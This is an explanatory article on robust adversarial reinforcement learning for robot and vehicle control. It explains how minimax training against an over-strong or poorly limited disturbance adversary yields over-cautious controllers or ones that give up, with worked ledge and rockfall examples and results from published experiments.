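# Over-conservative control policies from worst-case training, and how to limit the adversary

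## Training a controller against a learned adversary

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains a control policy, such as the program that drives a robot's joints, alongside a second policy that disturbs it. The second policy may push the robot, alter its motor commands or corrupt its sensor readings, and it learns from experience which disturbances do the most damage. Engineers usually train control policies in simulation, where a fall breaks nothing, but no simulator matches the real machine exactly. A policy that has learned to withstand well-aimed pushes should also cope better with a worn joint or a slippery floor.

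When the adversary is too strong, the controller may become far more cautious than its real task requires, or may stop attempting the task. Much of the later work on this method therefore studies how to limit the adversary.

### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition kernel P, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. The transition kernel gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that this probability does not depend on earlier history.

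Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot common in this literature, illustrates these components. It has a torso, thigh, lower leg and foot, and it moves in a vertical plane. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation describes the version in the Gymnasium software library, where the policy receives 11 numbers at each step: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. Its action is three torques, one for each joint. The reward for each step is 1 point for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode ends when the torso drops to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and otherwise after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time.

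A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every state. In current work it is nearly always a neural network. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps ahead (a little over half a second in Hopper) counts half as much as an immediate one. The transition kernel is stochastic, and often the policy is too, so we evaluate a policy μ by its expected return J(μ, P) under dynamics P. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest J under a single fixed P.

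### The zero-sum game

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues observed in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the effect resembles a force at the foot against the direction of motion. Listing every parameter that might differ between simulator and reality is impractical, and random pushes would rarely be the damaging ones, so they trained a second policy to find the damaging pushes. Engineers working in H-infinity control, a branch of control theory, had already treated nature as an opponent that picks the worst disturbance, and Morimoto and Doya brought that view into reinforcement learning in 2005.

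The policy that learns the task is the protagonist, μ, and the policy that disturbs it is the adversary, ν. At each step both observe the state s. The protagonist chooses an action a while the adversary chooses a disturbance w, and the next state depends on all three. The protagonist then receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. Since the two rewards always add up to zero, this is a two-player zero-sum game. Writing J(μ, ν) for the protagonist's expected return when the two policies act together, the protagonist's problem is

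max over μ [ min over ν of J(μ, ν) ].

The inner minimum is the protagonist's return against the adversary's most harmful reply. The outer maximum selects the policy for which this return is largest. Control engineers often state the same game in costs, with the signs reversed. In *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026), for example, the controller minimises an accumulated cost and the adversary maximises it.

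A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone. Pinto and colleagues noted that, for this kind of game, earlier theory shows that the minimax solution and the Nash equilibrium coincide, so swapping the order of the maximum and the minimum does not change the value. This theorem concerns ideal play and does not guarantee that two neural networks trained in small steps will reach the equilibrium. In general, the objective is neither concave in the maximising player's network weights nor convex in the minimising player's. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) lists this among the known problems of the method, along with a finding by Zhang and colleagues that training can be unstable even when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, one of the simplest cases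 in control theory.

### The alternating procedure

Computing the equilibrium exactly was out of the question for continuous robot control, because the work grows exponentially with the number of available actions. Pinto and colleagues approximated it by training the two policies in turn:

1. Give both networks random initial weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes in which both policies act, and record the states, the actions and the rewards. Pass the protagonist's actions and rewards to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts the protagonist's weights to raise its return. Repeat for a set number of updates.
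3. Freeze the protagonist. Run new episodes with both policies acting, and use the adversary's actions and rewards to adjust the adversary's weights, again for a set number of updates.
4. Return to step 2, and continue until the policies settle or the planned number of rounds runs out.

Each half of the cycle is ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent being trained can treat the other, whose weights are held fixed, as part of its environment. Any standard algorithm can therefore do the updating. The 2017 experiments used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far a single update can move the policy, on networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Training ran for 500 iterations on most tasks, and the team trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*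 (2025) describes the same alternation for small uncrewed aircraft, with the newer algorithm PPO as the optimiser.

Pinto and colleagues trained the adversary, rather than using a simpler fixed set of difficult disturbances, because the protagonist could overfit to a fixed opponent and learn to counter only its particular disturbances. A learning adversary targets another weakness once the protagonist has corrected the first.

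Adversarial training only works if the controller and the adversary improve at a similar pace. Lee and Lee describe adversaries that converge faster than the controller, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. *Keep on Going*, a 2025 study of humanoid robots, argues that the zero-sum form does not guarantee that the adversary keeps improving, and that a controller facing a weak adversary overfits to it. It gives the adversary a separate reward tied to the robot's safety failures, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

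### What the adversary may control

In Hopper, Pinto and colleagues let the adversary choose a horizontal and a vertical force to apply to the robot's foot at each step. The adversary learned to push horizontally against the direction of travel when the robot was in the air, and to counteract gravity and reduce friction when the foot was on the ground, which gave the foot less to push off from. In the two-legged Walker2D, the adversary applied forces to both feet, and in HalfCheetah, to both feet and the torso.

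The choice of the foot was deliberate. The designer of an adversary can use knowledge of the machine to aim disturbances at its weak points, and can also let the adversary do things the protagonist cannot, such as suddenly change the mass or friction mid-episode.

An adversary can do more than apply forces. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) formulates robust training as a single max-min problem in which the uncertain element may be the observed state, the action, the reward or the transition. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test suite of more than sixty tasks that divides disturbances in a similar way. One module falsifies what the policy observes, another changes its action before execution, and a third alters the environment itself, such as the length of the robot's torso or the strength of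 the wind.

These channels affect the robot differently. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a false observation leaves the robot's true state unchanged, so it does harm only if it changes the policy's decision. A push on the foot, however, changes the next state whatever the policy decides, and the rest of the episode continues from that state.

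Training against one kind of disturbance can also help with another. In the 2017 tests, policies trained against forces kept more of their return than the ordinary baseline when the experimenters changed the robot's mass or the ground friction. In 2026, Lee and Lee also found that training against forces helped controllers handle changed masses, though the benefit was much clearer on a double pendulum than on a single one.

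### Nominal return, worst-case return and the uncertainty set

The nominal dynamics, P₀, are the environment's dynamics as the designer modelled them, with no adversary acting. The nominal return of a policy μ is its expected return under these dynamics, J(μ, P₀).

The uncertainty set, U, contains all the environments from which the adversary may choose. Chen and colleagues define it as the set of transition kernels within a given distance of the nominal one, and call that distance the radius. An adversary that pushes a foot fits the same description. Each way of pushing, combined with the simulator, amounts to a slightly different environment, and the limit on the force determines which environments are in the set. A policy's worst-case return is the lowest expected return it gets anywhere in the set:

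worst-case return of μ = min of J(μ, P) over all P in U.

Minimax training means choosing the policy for which this number is highest.

Suppose one gait earns Hopper 3,000 points undisturbed and 500 against its worst disturbance, while a slower gait earns 2,000 and 900. Minimax training selects the slower gait because it compares only the worst-case returns, 500 and 900, and ignores the 1,000 points of nominal return lost. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely such disturbances are in use, which the objective does not take into account.

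Enlarging the set of environments the adversary can choose from either lowers a given policy's worst-case return or leaves it unchanged, because the minimum is taken over more environments. The policy's nominal return stays the same, but which policy has the highest worst-case return can change.

In practice, nobody computes the minimum return for a robot like Hopper. Pinto and colleagues estimated it by freezing the trained protagonist and training a new adversary against it. Such an estimate can be too high, because a stronger adversary might have lowered the return further.

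### Adversary strength

The limit on the adversary determines the size of the uncertainty set. When the limit is zero, the adversary can do nothing, so the set contains only the nominal dynamics and the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the limit at 20% of the maximum acceleration and steering in its experiments with a road vehicle.

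Pinto and colleagues explained the intermediate settings in terms of percentiles. They wanted a policy that does well in the worst few per cent of outcomes, as measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR). An adversary steers training towards those outcomes, and they wrote that a stronger adversary makes training optimise for a lower percentile. The force limit therefore serves as a proxy for the percentile, but they gave no formula for converting between them, so a designer who wants protection against the worst 5% of cases cannot look up the corresponding force.

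They also recognized the risk of making the adversary too strong. Very large forces heavily bias the sample of experience and make learning unstable, and "an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from achieving the task." Their own experiments avoided such forces, and returns without disturbances mostly matched or exceeded the baseline's. An adversary without a limit will not avoid excessive forces on its own. Lee and Lee observe that its reward rises with the protagonist's cost, so it can keep gaining simply by enlarging the disturbance.

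### Timidity and giving up

A strong adversary can either make a policy more robust or prevent it from learning. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a narrow bridge. If another path is only slightly worse, the policy learns from disturbances near the bridge to take that path, which is the robustness the designer wanted. If the bridge is the only way across and disturbances make crossing it practically impossible, the policy learns nothing, however long it trains.

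A timid policy can still choose between a bold course and a cautious one. The cautious course has the higher worst-case return, but it loses far more nominal return than the dangers the machine will meet can justify. In Hopper, for example, a robot that balanced on the spot for a whole episode would collect nearly 1,000 points just for staying upright, while the Farama Foundation lists 3,800 as the reward threshold for the task. Against an adversary that punishes every hop, standing still may well be the correct solution to the minimax problem. In that case, the problem is the choice of uncertainty set, not the optimiser.

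Giving up, by contrast, happens when the adversary can topple the robot within a few steps whatever the robot does. Every policy, bold or cautious, then has about the same worst-case return, so the protagonist's trials provide almost no information about how to improve. More training or a better optimiser does not help, because no policy can succeed under those disturbances.

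## How worst-case training makes a policy timid

A small route-choice problem shows how a policy can solve the minimax problem exactly and still be too cautious.

### The ledge example

A robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal. It can walk along a ledge or take a detour. The ledge has a penalty of 2, so an undisturbed crossing gives a return of 8. The detour is longer and has a penalty of 6, so its return is 4. If the robot stays where it is, its return is 0. Pushes happen only on the ledge, and a robot that gets pushed falls, which makes the return for the whole episode −20.

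| Choice | No push | Push on the ledge | Push with probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 8 | −20 | 8 − 28p |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last entry for the ledge is the average of the two outcomes, 8(1 − p) − 20p, which simplifies to 8 − 28p. This is more than the detour's 4 as long as p is below 1/7, or about 14%.

Suppose the adversary may choose any p up to some limit. A higher p always lowers the ledge's return, so the adversary chooses the limit, and the ledge's worst-case return is 8 minus 28 times that limit. The detour's worst-case return is 4 whatever the limit. Minimax training therefore picks the ledge when the limit is below 1/7 and the detour when it is above. The nominal return of the chosen policy drops abruptly from 8 to 4 as the limit crosses 1/7, and raising the limit further, even to 1, doesn't change the policy.

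Minimax training chooses the detour regardless of how often pushes actually occur. If a push comes in 5% of crossings, the ledge has an expected return of 6.6 per episode, and the detour returns 2.6 less. At 25%, the ledge's expected return falls to 1, and the detour returns 3 more.

Protection does not always look like hesitation: robust linear controllers often act more forcefully than ordinary ones.

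### Bad luck at every step

The ledge example represents all the danger with one number, but a real controller acts hundreds of times in an episode, and the adversary can usually choose again each time.

A robot with a 0.02 chance of falling at each step finishes a 20-step walk with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the adversary can raise the chance of a fall to 0.1 at only one step, the robot still finishes 61% of the time. If the adversary can do this at every step, the probability drops to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

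The same arithmetic can change the choice of route. Suppose crossing the ledge takes 20 steps and the true chance of a push during the crossing is 5%, or about 0.26% per step. A designer who wants some margin lets the adversary push with a probability of up to 1% per step, which gives an 18% chance of a push over 20 steps. The ledge is then worth 2.9, so the policy takes the detour.

Mathematicians study this effect in robust Markov decision processes, where the transition kernel is unknown but lies in an uncertainty set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls such a set s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product with one factor for each state:

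U = U₁ × U₂ × U₃ × …

Here U₁ contains the possible transitions out of state 1, U₂ those out of state 2, and so on. The name comes from the rectangle, which contains every pairing of an x from one interval with a y from another. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary can likewise pair the worst transitions out of one state with the worst out of any other. An sa-rectangular set also lets the adversary choose separately for each action in each state.

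Real uncertainty is often correlated across states. The friction of a uniform floor may be unknown, but it is the same at the tenth step as at the first. A rectangular uncertainty set would let the adversary make the floor slippery wherever the robot pushes off and sticky wherever its foot has to slide.

In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an episode starts in one of two states with equal probability, and a single unknown probability p governs the transitions out of both. The worst value is p = 1 for the first state and p = 0 for the second. Since p cannot take both values at once, the protagonist can guarantee an average return of 0.25. If the adversary may set p separately in each state, the best guarantee is 0.

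The equation for a policy's worst-case value shows how the pessimism builds up. For an s-rectangular set, the value v of a state s satisfies

v(s) = min over transitions in Uₛ of E[r + γv(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and the expectation E covers both the policy's choice of action and the transition. The value v(s′) on the right contains a minimum of its own, and so does the value of the state after that. Each step's bad luck therefore comes on top of the bad luck assumed for all later steps.

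A learned adversary can choose the worst conditions for each state separately, even if the designer didn't intend this, because it picks each disturbance after seeing the current state. Grand-Clément proves that such an adversary is as powerful as one choosing from the smallest rectangular set that contains the original uncertainty set. So even if a designer carefully specifies how conditions in different states are linked, letting the adversary react to the state removes all of those links.

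An adversary that can keep changing its choice also makes experience useless to the protagonist. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly returns to a fork where one action leads to a reward and the other to nothing. If the arrangement is unknown but fixed, one try reveals it, and the agent can expect 9.5 rewards in ten visits. If the adversary can swap the two actions before every visit, the agent can do no better than choose at random and expect 5.

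Researchers keep the rectangular assumption mainly because it makes the computation manageable. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best robust policy is strongly NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Even the worst-case return of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard to compute. With an s-rectangular set, however, one can apply the equation above repeatedly to any initial guess for v, and the error shrinks by at least a factor of γ each time. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) showed that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only tractable ones if nothing is assumed about the rewards. Work on them continues, for example in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026).

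Some models link the states through a few shared factors. Grand-Clément shows that if the reward depends only on the current state and action, this linking doesn't make the worst case less pessimistic for memoryless policies, because each one has the same worst-case return as under the sa-rectangular set built around the linked set. Limits across time, such as a cap on the number of disturbances in an episode, do undo the compounding.

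How unrealistic is it to assume the worst at every step? Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, objected that all parameters rarely take their worst values at the same time, and they derived a bound on how many are likely to. If parameters deviate from their nominal values independently, and m is the expected number of deviations, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is no more than

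m + ⅓L(1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = log(1/δ).

If each step of the 20-step walk has a 5% chance of being bad, with a fall probability of 0.1 instead of 0.02, the expected number of bad steps is 1. The bound is then 4.6, so with 95% confidence there are at most four bad steps. With four, the robot gets across about 47% of the time. The rectangular figure of 12% is its chance of getting across when all twenty steps are bad, which would happen about once in 10²⁶ walks.

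This argument depends heavily on the steps being independent. If they are bad because the whole floor is wet, they are all bad together, and 12% is the right figure for a wet day. The designer has to know whether the dangers share a cause before dismissing the worst case as a rare coincidence.

### Disturbances that deployment never produces

An uncertainty set can also contain conditions the machine will never meet, and a single one may be enough to change the policy. Suppose the chance of a push on the real ledge never exceeds 0.1. The ledge is then worth at least 5.2, and a policy trained on the realistic range takes it. If the simulator also includes one gale in which the chance is 0.5, the ledge's worst-case return falls to −6 and the policy takes the detour. The gale could be one condition among a thousand, and the other 999 would not affect the choice.

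Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, give the example of a helicopter controller whose adversary can set the environment's parameters to physically impossible values. To raise its return under those values, the controller has to give up performance in the conditions it will actually fly in. They add that even if the worst disturbance in the set is realistic, a single adversary that learns in small steps may stay on unrealistic ones for a long time during training, so the controller spends its training on those.

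Narrowing the set of conditions the adversary can produce can make the policy less timid, but a minimax guarantee covers only the conditions in that set. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, point out that a set that is too narrow therefore leaves the policy exposed to reasonable conditions the designer forgot. In their example, a warehouse robot's developer cannot say in advance which layouts, events and objects the robot will encounter, and so has good reason to let the simulator vary widely. As the simulator grows more complex, writing rules by hand to exclude every unrealistic combination becomes impractical. The developer is then left with a wide set because the deployment conditions are unknown, and training against that set makes the policy timid.

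### Timid policies in experiments

The best-known report of timidity in a trained controller, *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, describes a simulated car on an empty three-lane road. The car starts in the middle lane at 10 metres per second and has ten seconds to settle into a randomly assigned lane while an adversary disturbs its acceleration and steering. The team trained one ordinary policy and four robust ones, and ran each for 500 episodes per test. They measured efficiency as the average reward without the collision penalty, and safety as the share of episodes that ended in a crash.

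Training with a zero-sum adversary produced three kinds of failure. Some policies became "too conservative" and performed poorly. Some never recovered from crashes early in training, and their performance stayed low. In other cases the adversary applied the maximum disturbance all the time, and the protagonist overfitted to that. In later tests that changed the car's dynamics, by limiting how fast the steering could turn or by varying the distance between the axles, most of the robust policies did worse than the ordinary one in both efficiency and safety.

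A policy that is merely timid should be slow and safe, like the robot on the detour. These policies were slower and also crashed more, so over-caution can be only part of the explanation. The team suspected that the adversary had become too strong for the protagonist to recover from, so that training settled at a poor solution. That would be a failure to solve the game, whereas in the ledge example the game is solved correctly.

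One of the four robust policies did show the expected trade-off: under the changed dynamics, it was safer than the ordinary policy and earned slightly less reward. Its training gave the adversary an extra reward for holding back, and each player learned against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. When the team trained a new adversary against the finished policy, the policy never crashed, and its reward stayed at about 400. Later driving research has also moved away from the strict zero-sum game. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained against an adversary with its own objective, aimed at safety-critical events, and reported a success rate under attack at least 27.9% better than that of earlier methods.

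The simulations of Mannor and colleagues are a cleaner case because they solved their problem by exact calculation, so poor training cannot explain the result. They modelled a shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day, but twenty come on a few random days. The shop pays to store goods and pays a penalty for every shortage, and both costs rise with the square of the quantity. A policy that planned for a rush every day and one that planned for none both did worse than a policy that planned for roughly the expected number of rushes. A shop that plans for a rush every day keeps paying for stock that few customers come to buy.

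### When caution is justified

Nobody can call a policy over-conservative without saying where it will be used. The comparison needs a stated deployment distribution D, which says how likely each environment is once the machine is at work. The cost of caution is then

max over μ of E[J(μ, P)] − E[J(μ_minimax, P)],

where P is drawn from D in both terms. The first term is the best average return that any policy could earn in deployment, and the second is the average return of the policy that minimax training chose. If the difference is zero, the caution costs nothing on average, however timid the behaviour may look. On a ledge with a 5% chance of a push, the difference is 6.6 − 4 = 2.6.

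The distribution should include the designer's own uncertainty. Suppose a robot will be sent to one of two equally common kinds of site, one with a 2% chance of a push and the other with a 30% chance, and it cannot tell them apart. The average chance is 16%, which is above 1/7, so the detour is the better policy. The robot will look needlessly timid at the 2% sites, where the ledge is worth 7.4, but no policy can do better on average without telling the sites apart.

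Often the designer has no distribution, only limited data. Wiesemann and colleagues proposed using the data to build an uncertainty set that contains the true model with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The policy then achieves at least its worst-case return with the same confidence, because the guarantee can fail only if the true model lies outside the set.

For the ledge, this gives a rule for when to stop being careful. After ten crossings without a push, the designer can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.26. The ledge's guaranteed return is then about 0.75, and the detour is the better choice. After twenty crossings without a push, the bound falls to about 0.14, the guaranteed return rises to 4.1, and the robot should take the ledge. If p later turns out to be 0.05, the detour will have returned 2.6 less than the ledge each time, on average, but the designer could not have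 known that after ten crossings. A robot that takes the detour also learns nothing more about the ledge, so it will stay cautious unless someone collects the evidence another way.

Average return may also be the wrong standard. Lanier and colleagues note that optimising the average can be unacceptable where safety or regulation requires good performance in rare conditions and the policy can't be validated well enough beforehand. Sometimes the reward understates the harm from an accident. If a fall destroys the robot and the true loss is 200 instead of 20, the ledge is worth 8 − 208p, and the detour is better once p exceeds 1/52, or about 2%. At a 5% chance of a push, the ledge is worth −2.4, so the robot was right to avoid it even though it looked too timid.

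## When the adversary makes the task impossible

In the ledge example, the detour always leads to the goal, so even a robot that assumes the worst can reach it. Suppose the adversary can also close the detour with a rockfall when the weather makes a push on the ledge certain. A robot that sets out on the detour then incurs the penalty of 6 and never receives the reward of 10.

| Choice | No push | Push on the ledge | Rockfall and push | Worst case |
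|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 8 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | −6 | −6 |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staying put now has the highest worst-case return. Minimax training therefore produces a robot that never moves, although it could reach the goal in two of the three conditions. If rockfalls happen in 1% of real episodes, the robot forgoes the average return of 3.9 that it would get by taking the detour.

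Limiting how often the adversary may cause a rockfall can keep the policy from staying put. If a rockfall has probability q, the detour is worth 4 − 10q, which is better than staying put as long as q is below 0.4. Once the limit on q passes 0.4, the chosen policy is to stay put, and its nominal return drops from 4 to 0.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) give a more extreme example in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. One policy scores 0 in both of two environments, while another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Minimax training picks the first policy because its worst score is 1 point higher, even though it scores 100 points less in the first environment.

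### Why the adversary settles on unsolvable conditions

The game is zero-sum, so when the robot takes the detour, the adversary gets −4 if it pushes or does nothing and +6 if it causes a rockfall. It therefore learns to cause rockfalls.

The same thing happens in larger problems, because the adversary's reward for a hard but solvable condition shrinks as the protagonist learns to cope with it, while its reward for an unsolvable one does not. When Dennis and colleagues let an adversary design mazes, for example, the surest way to keep the protagonist's score down was to wall off the goal.

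In the ledge example, training then stalls. Once the robot stays put, the adversary gets 0 whatever it does, so it has no incentive to return to conditions the robot could handle. The robot loses points whenever it tries to move during a rockfall. It would start moving again if the adversary's rockfall rate happened to drift below 40%, but neither player's reward pushes training in that direction.

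### Surrender and loss of the learning signal

A protagonist facing an impossible task can stop trying for two different reasons.

In surrender, not trying is the best reply to the adversary, because trying lowers the return and cannot succeed. For example, the robot that stays put has solved the game correctly, and its policy and the adversary's form a Nash equilibrium. Learning works normally on the way to this equilibrium. Each failed attempt returns −6 or −20, so the algorithm makes such attempts less likely.

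In loss of the learning signal, every policy gets the same return, as when the adversary can topple the robot whatever it does. The usual methods for continuous control adjust the policy by an amount that is, on average, proportional to

E[(R − b) ∇ log μ(a | s)].

Here R is the return that followed action a in state s, b is a baseline such as the average return, and ∇ log μ(a | s) is the change in the network's weights that would make the action more likely. Actions that led to better returns than the baseline become more likely, and the others become less likely. When all returns are the same, R equals b in every episode and the update is zero. Apart from random drift, the policy stays roughly as it was, which could be anything from a half-learned gait to random twitching.

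When failure is certain, doing nothing is as good as any other policy, and it is strictly the best one if the reward also penalizes effort. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose adversary chooses a snowstorm and an initial speed so extreme that the car is bound to lose its grip. The reward penalizes only failure, so all policies score the same. If it also slightly penalized braking or steering, doing nothing would score highest.

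Letting the robot see the rockfall does not solve the problem. A robot that stays put only when the detour is closed is clearly better than one that never moves, but both have a worst-case return of 0, so the minimax objective scores them equally. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this for policies that observe which environment they are in. If V is the best return that any policy can achieve in the environments the adversary chooses, then some minimax-optimal policy does no better in each of the other environments than the lowest achievable return that is at least V. During a rockfall V is 0, so a robot that also returns 0 on every clear day still counts as optimal.

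### The Hopper experiment

In 2020, Dennis and colleagues showed how an adversary can make a robot's task unsolvable. They used a version of Hopper in which the adversary added torque to each joint at every step. The agents first trained for 100 iterations with no adversary. Over the next 300 iterations, the adversary's maximum torque grew from 10% to 100% of the robot's own, and training then continued with the adversary at full strength.

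At full strength, the adversary drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. The resulting policies also did poorly when the team changed the robot's mass and the floor's friction.

Adding the two torques suggests why an equally strong adversary is so damaging. If the robot can apply a torque between −1 and 1 at a joint, and the adversary constantly adds 1, the total lies between 0 and 2. The robot can cancel the disturbance, but it can't push the joint in the negative direction, and hopping requires joints to bend and straighten alternately. If the adversary has only a tenth of the robot's strength, the total can still range from −0.9 to 1.1, so the robot can drive the joint both ways.

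The adversary didn't need to react to the robot's movements. Its only input was the number of the current time step, so it applied a sequence of torques regardless of whether the robot was in the air, on the ground or already falling.

Under Hopper's normal reward, a robot that simply balanced would have scored well above zero. If the modified version kept that reward, a score near zero means the robot was falling almost immediately, which looks more like a lost learning signal than an overly cautious policy.

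Dennis and colleagues also trained an adversary with the same torque limits but rewarded it for regret. The task remained solvable in that run, so the adversary's strength alone does not explain why the task became impossible.

### The highway-merging experiment

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, found a similar collapse in a driving simulator. The protagonist drove a car on a ramp and had to merge into the main lane without hitting another car or the end of the ramp. The adversary controlled how aggressively the other car accelerated. That car had to stay in the middle lane, but the protagonist could change lanes. In the standard zero-sum version, the adversary got three updates for each one the protagonist got.

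After about 20 iterations, the adversary had learned to block the main lane before the protagonist's car could enter it. The protagonist's reward fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there, and the final policy only drove the car into the end of the ramp.

Huang and colleagues measured this reward with no adversary acting, so the low score reflects what the car had learned. They averaged over five training runs and 48 episodes for each policy. The zero reported for Hopper was the reward during training, while the adversary was still applying its torques. The merging result is therefore more direct evidence that training against an adversary that makes the task impossible can ruin behaviour in ordinary conditions. A car trained with no adversary quickly learned to merge in those conditions, though it did badly when the other car became more aggressive.

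Hitting the end of the ramp is a failure too, so the car had not found a safe alternative like staying put. This again suggests a lost learning signal. The car may still have surrendered if a collision in the main lane was penalized more than hitting the end of the ramp, since the ramp would then have been the less harmful outcome.

The three-to-one update ratio is another possible cause. An adversary that learns much faster than the protagonist can block the lane before the protagonist learns to merge, even if a skilled driver could have found a gap. The team's own method, a Stackelberg game in which the protagonist anticipates the adversary's reply, did learn to merge. But it changed both the adversary's objective and the protagonist's learning rule, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

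### Why sparse rewards make collapse easier

A sparse reward is one the protagonist receives rarely, often only when it completes the task. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, an agent that reached the goal at step M of a maximum T received 1 − 0.9M/T, and one that never reached it received nothing. All agents that failed therefore got the same score, even if one came within a step of the goal and another walked in circles.

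When the policy is rewarded only for reaching the goal, the adversary can remove the learning signal without making the task impossible, by making success too rare for the current policy to find. Suppose the policy reaches the goal once in 1,000 attempts and each update uses 30 episodes. Only about 3% of updates will include a success. The rest will give the learning algorithm no information about how to improve, just as if the goal were unreachable.

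Hopper's reward is dense, meaning the robot earns some points at every step. A robot that stays up for twelve steps scores more than one that stays up for ten, so the algorithm can still improve the policy even when no policy can finish the episode. The adversary can remove this signal only by making all policies fall at about the same time. However, dense rewards often include a penalty for effort. If no progress is possible, the best response is to save energy, so the policy can learn to give up.

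In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported a collapse under sparse rewards. In one of their tasks, a simulated mouse looked for cheese in a maze. The adversary kept a stock of up to 4,096 training mazes, selecting those on which the mouse had recently scored lowest. It soon filled the stock with mazes with an estimated score of zero. In most runs, about 80% of these mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes.

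The resulting policies failed even on ordinary mazes. The team suspects that the mouse never received any reward and so had nothing to learn from. Roughly 20% of the mazes did have a way through, but they evidently did not provide enough successes to prevent this.

Unsolvable mazes don't always stop learning completely. In the 2020 maze experiments, agents trained against a return-minimising adversary learned to solve mazes about as long as those solved by agents trained on random mazes. On a difficult test maze called Labyrinth, the agents trained against the adversary succeeded in 10% of trials, compared with none for random training and 40% for the regret-based method.

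Even an untrained adversary can produce too many impossible tasks, including when its objective gives it no reason to prefer them. Dennis and colleagues tried two ways for the adversary to build a maze. In one, it chose positions for the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls. In the other, it went through all 169 squares in order and decided what to put on each. Agents trained with the square-by-square version solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the other version. The team's explanation is that an adversary choosing at random, as it does at the start of training, makes more impossible mazes when it builds square by square, so the agents never start learning.

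### Telling surrender from failed optimisation

Reward can collapse even when the task is still possible. The protagonist may have settled on a poor policy when a better one was available, or lost a skill while the adversary kept changing. To check whether the task is possible, one can freeze the adversary and train a new policy against it from random weights. Pinto and colleagues did the reverse in their worst-case test, freezing the policy and training an adversary against it.

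The test estimates how much the protagonist could gain by changing its policy:

gap = [max over μ′ of J(μ′, ν)] − J(μ, ν).

Here μ is the collapsed protagonist, ν is the frozen adversary and μ′ is any other policy. The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium by definition, so if a fresh policy does clearly better than μ against ν, the protagonist has not surrendered at an equilibrium. If the fresh policy does no better, comparing the returns of several different policies helps distinguish surrender from an impossible task with no signal.

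| Cause of the collapse | Fresh policy against the frozen adversary | Other policies against the same adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | No better | Those that attempt the task score lower |
| Impossible task with no signal | No better | All score about the same |
| Failed optimisation | Better | At least one scores higher |

According to So and colleagues, a single safe run proves that a condition is solvable if the dynamics have no randomness, whereas a failed run may only mean that the policy was weak. A policy trained from scratch on a hard condition may fail because some conditions require skills that can be learned only on easier ones. The test is therefore worth repeating with several random starts, and also with a policy that has already learned the task under nominal dynamics.

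If the fresh policy succeeds against the frozen adversary, the protagonist had missed a better reply. But the fresh policy may have exploited a weakness that further training would remove from the adversary, so its success does not show that any policy could withstand an adversary that keeps learning.

Huang and colleagues built a similar check into their method. At each iteration, they trained an additional "oracle" agent against the current adversary and used its return to estimate the best achievable return.

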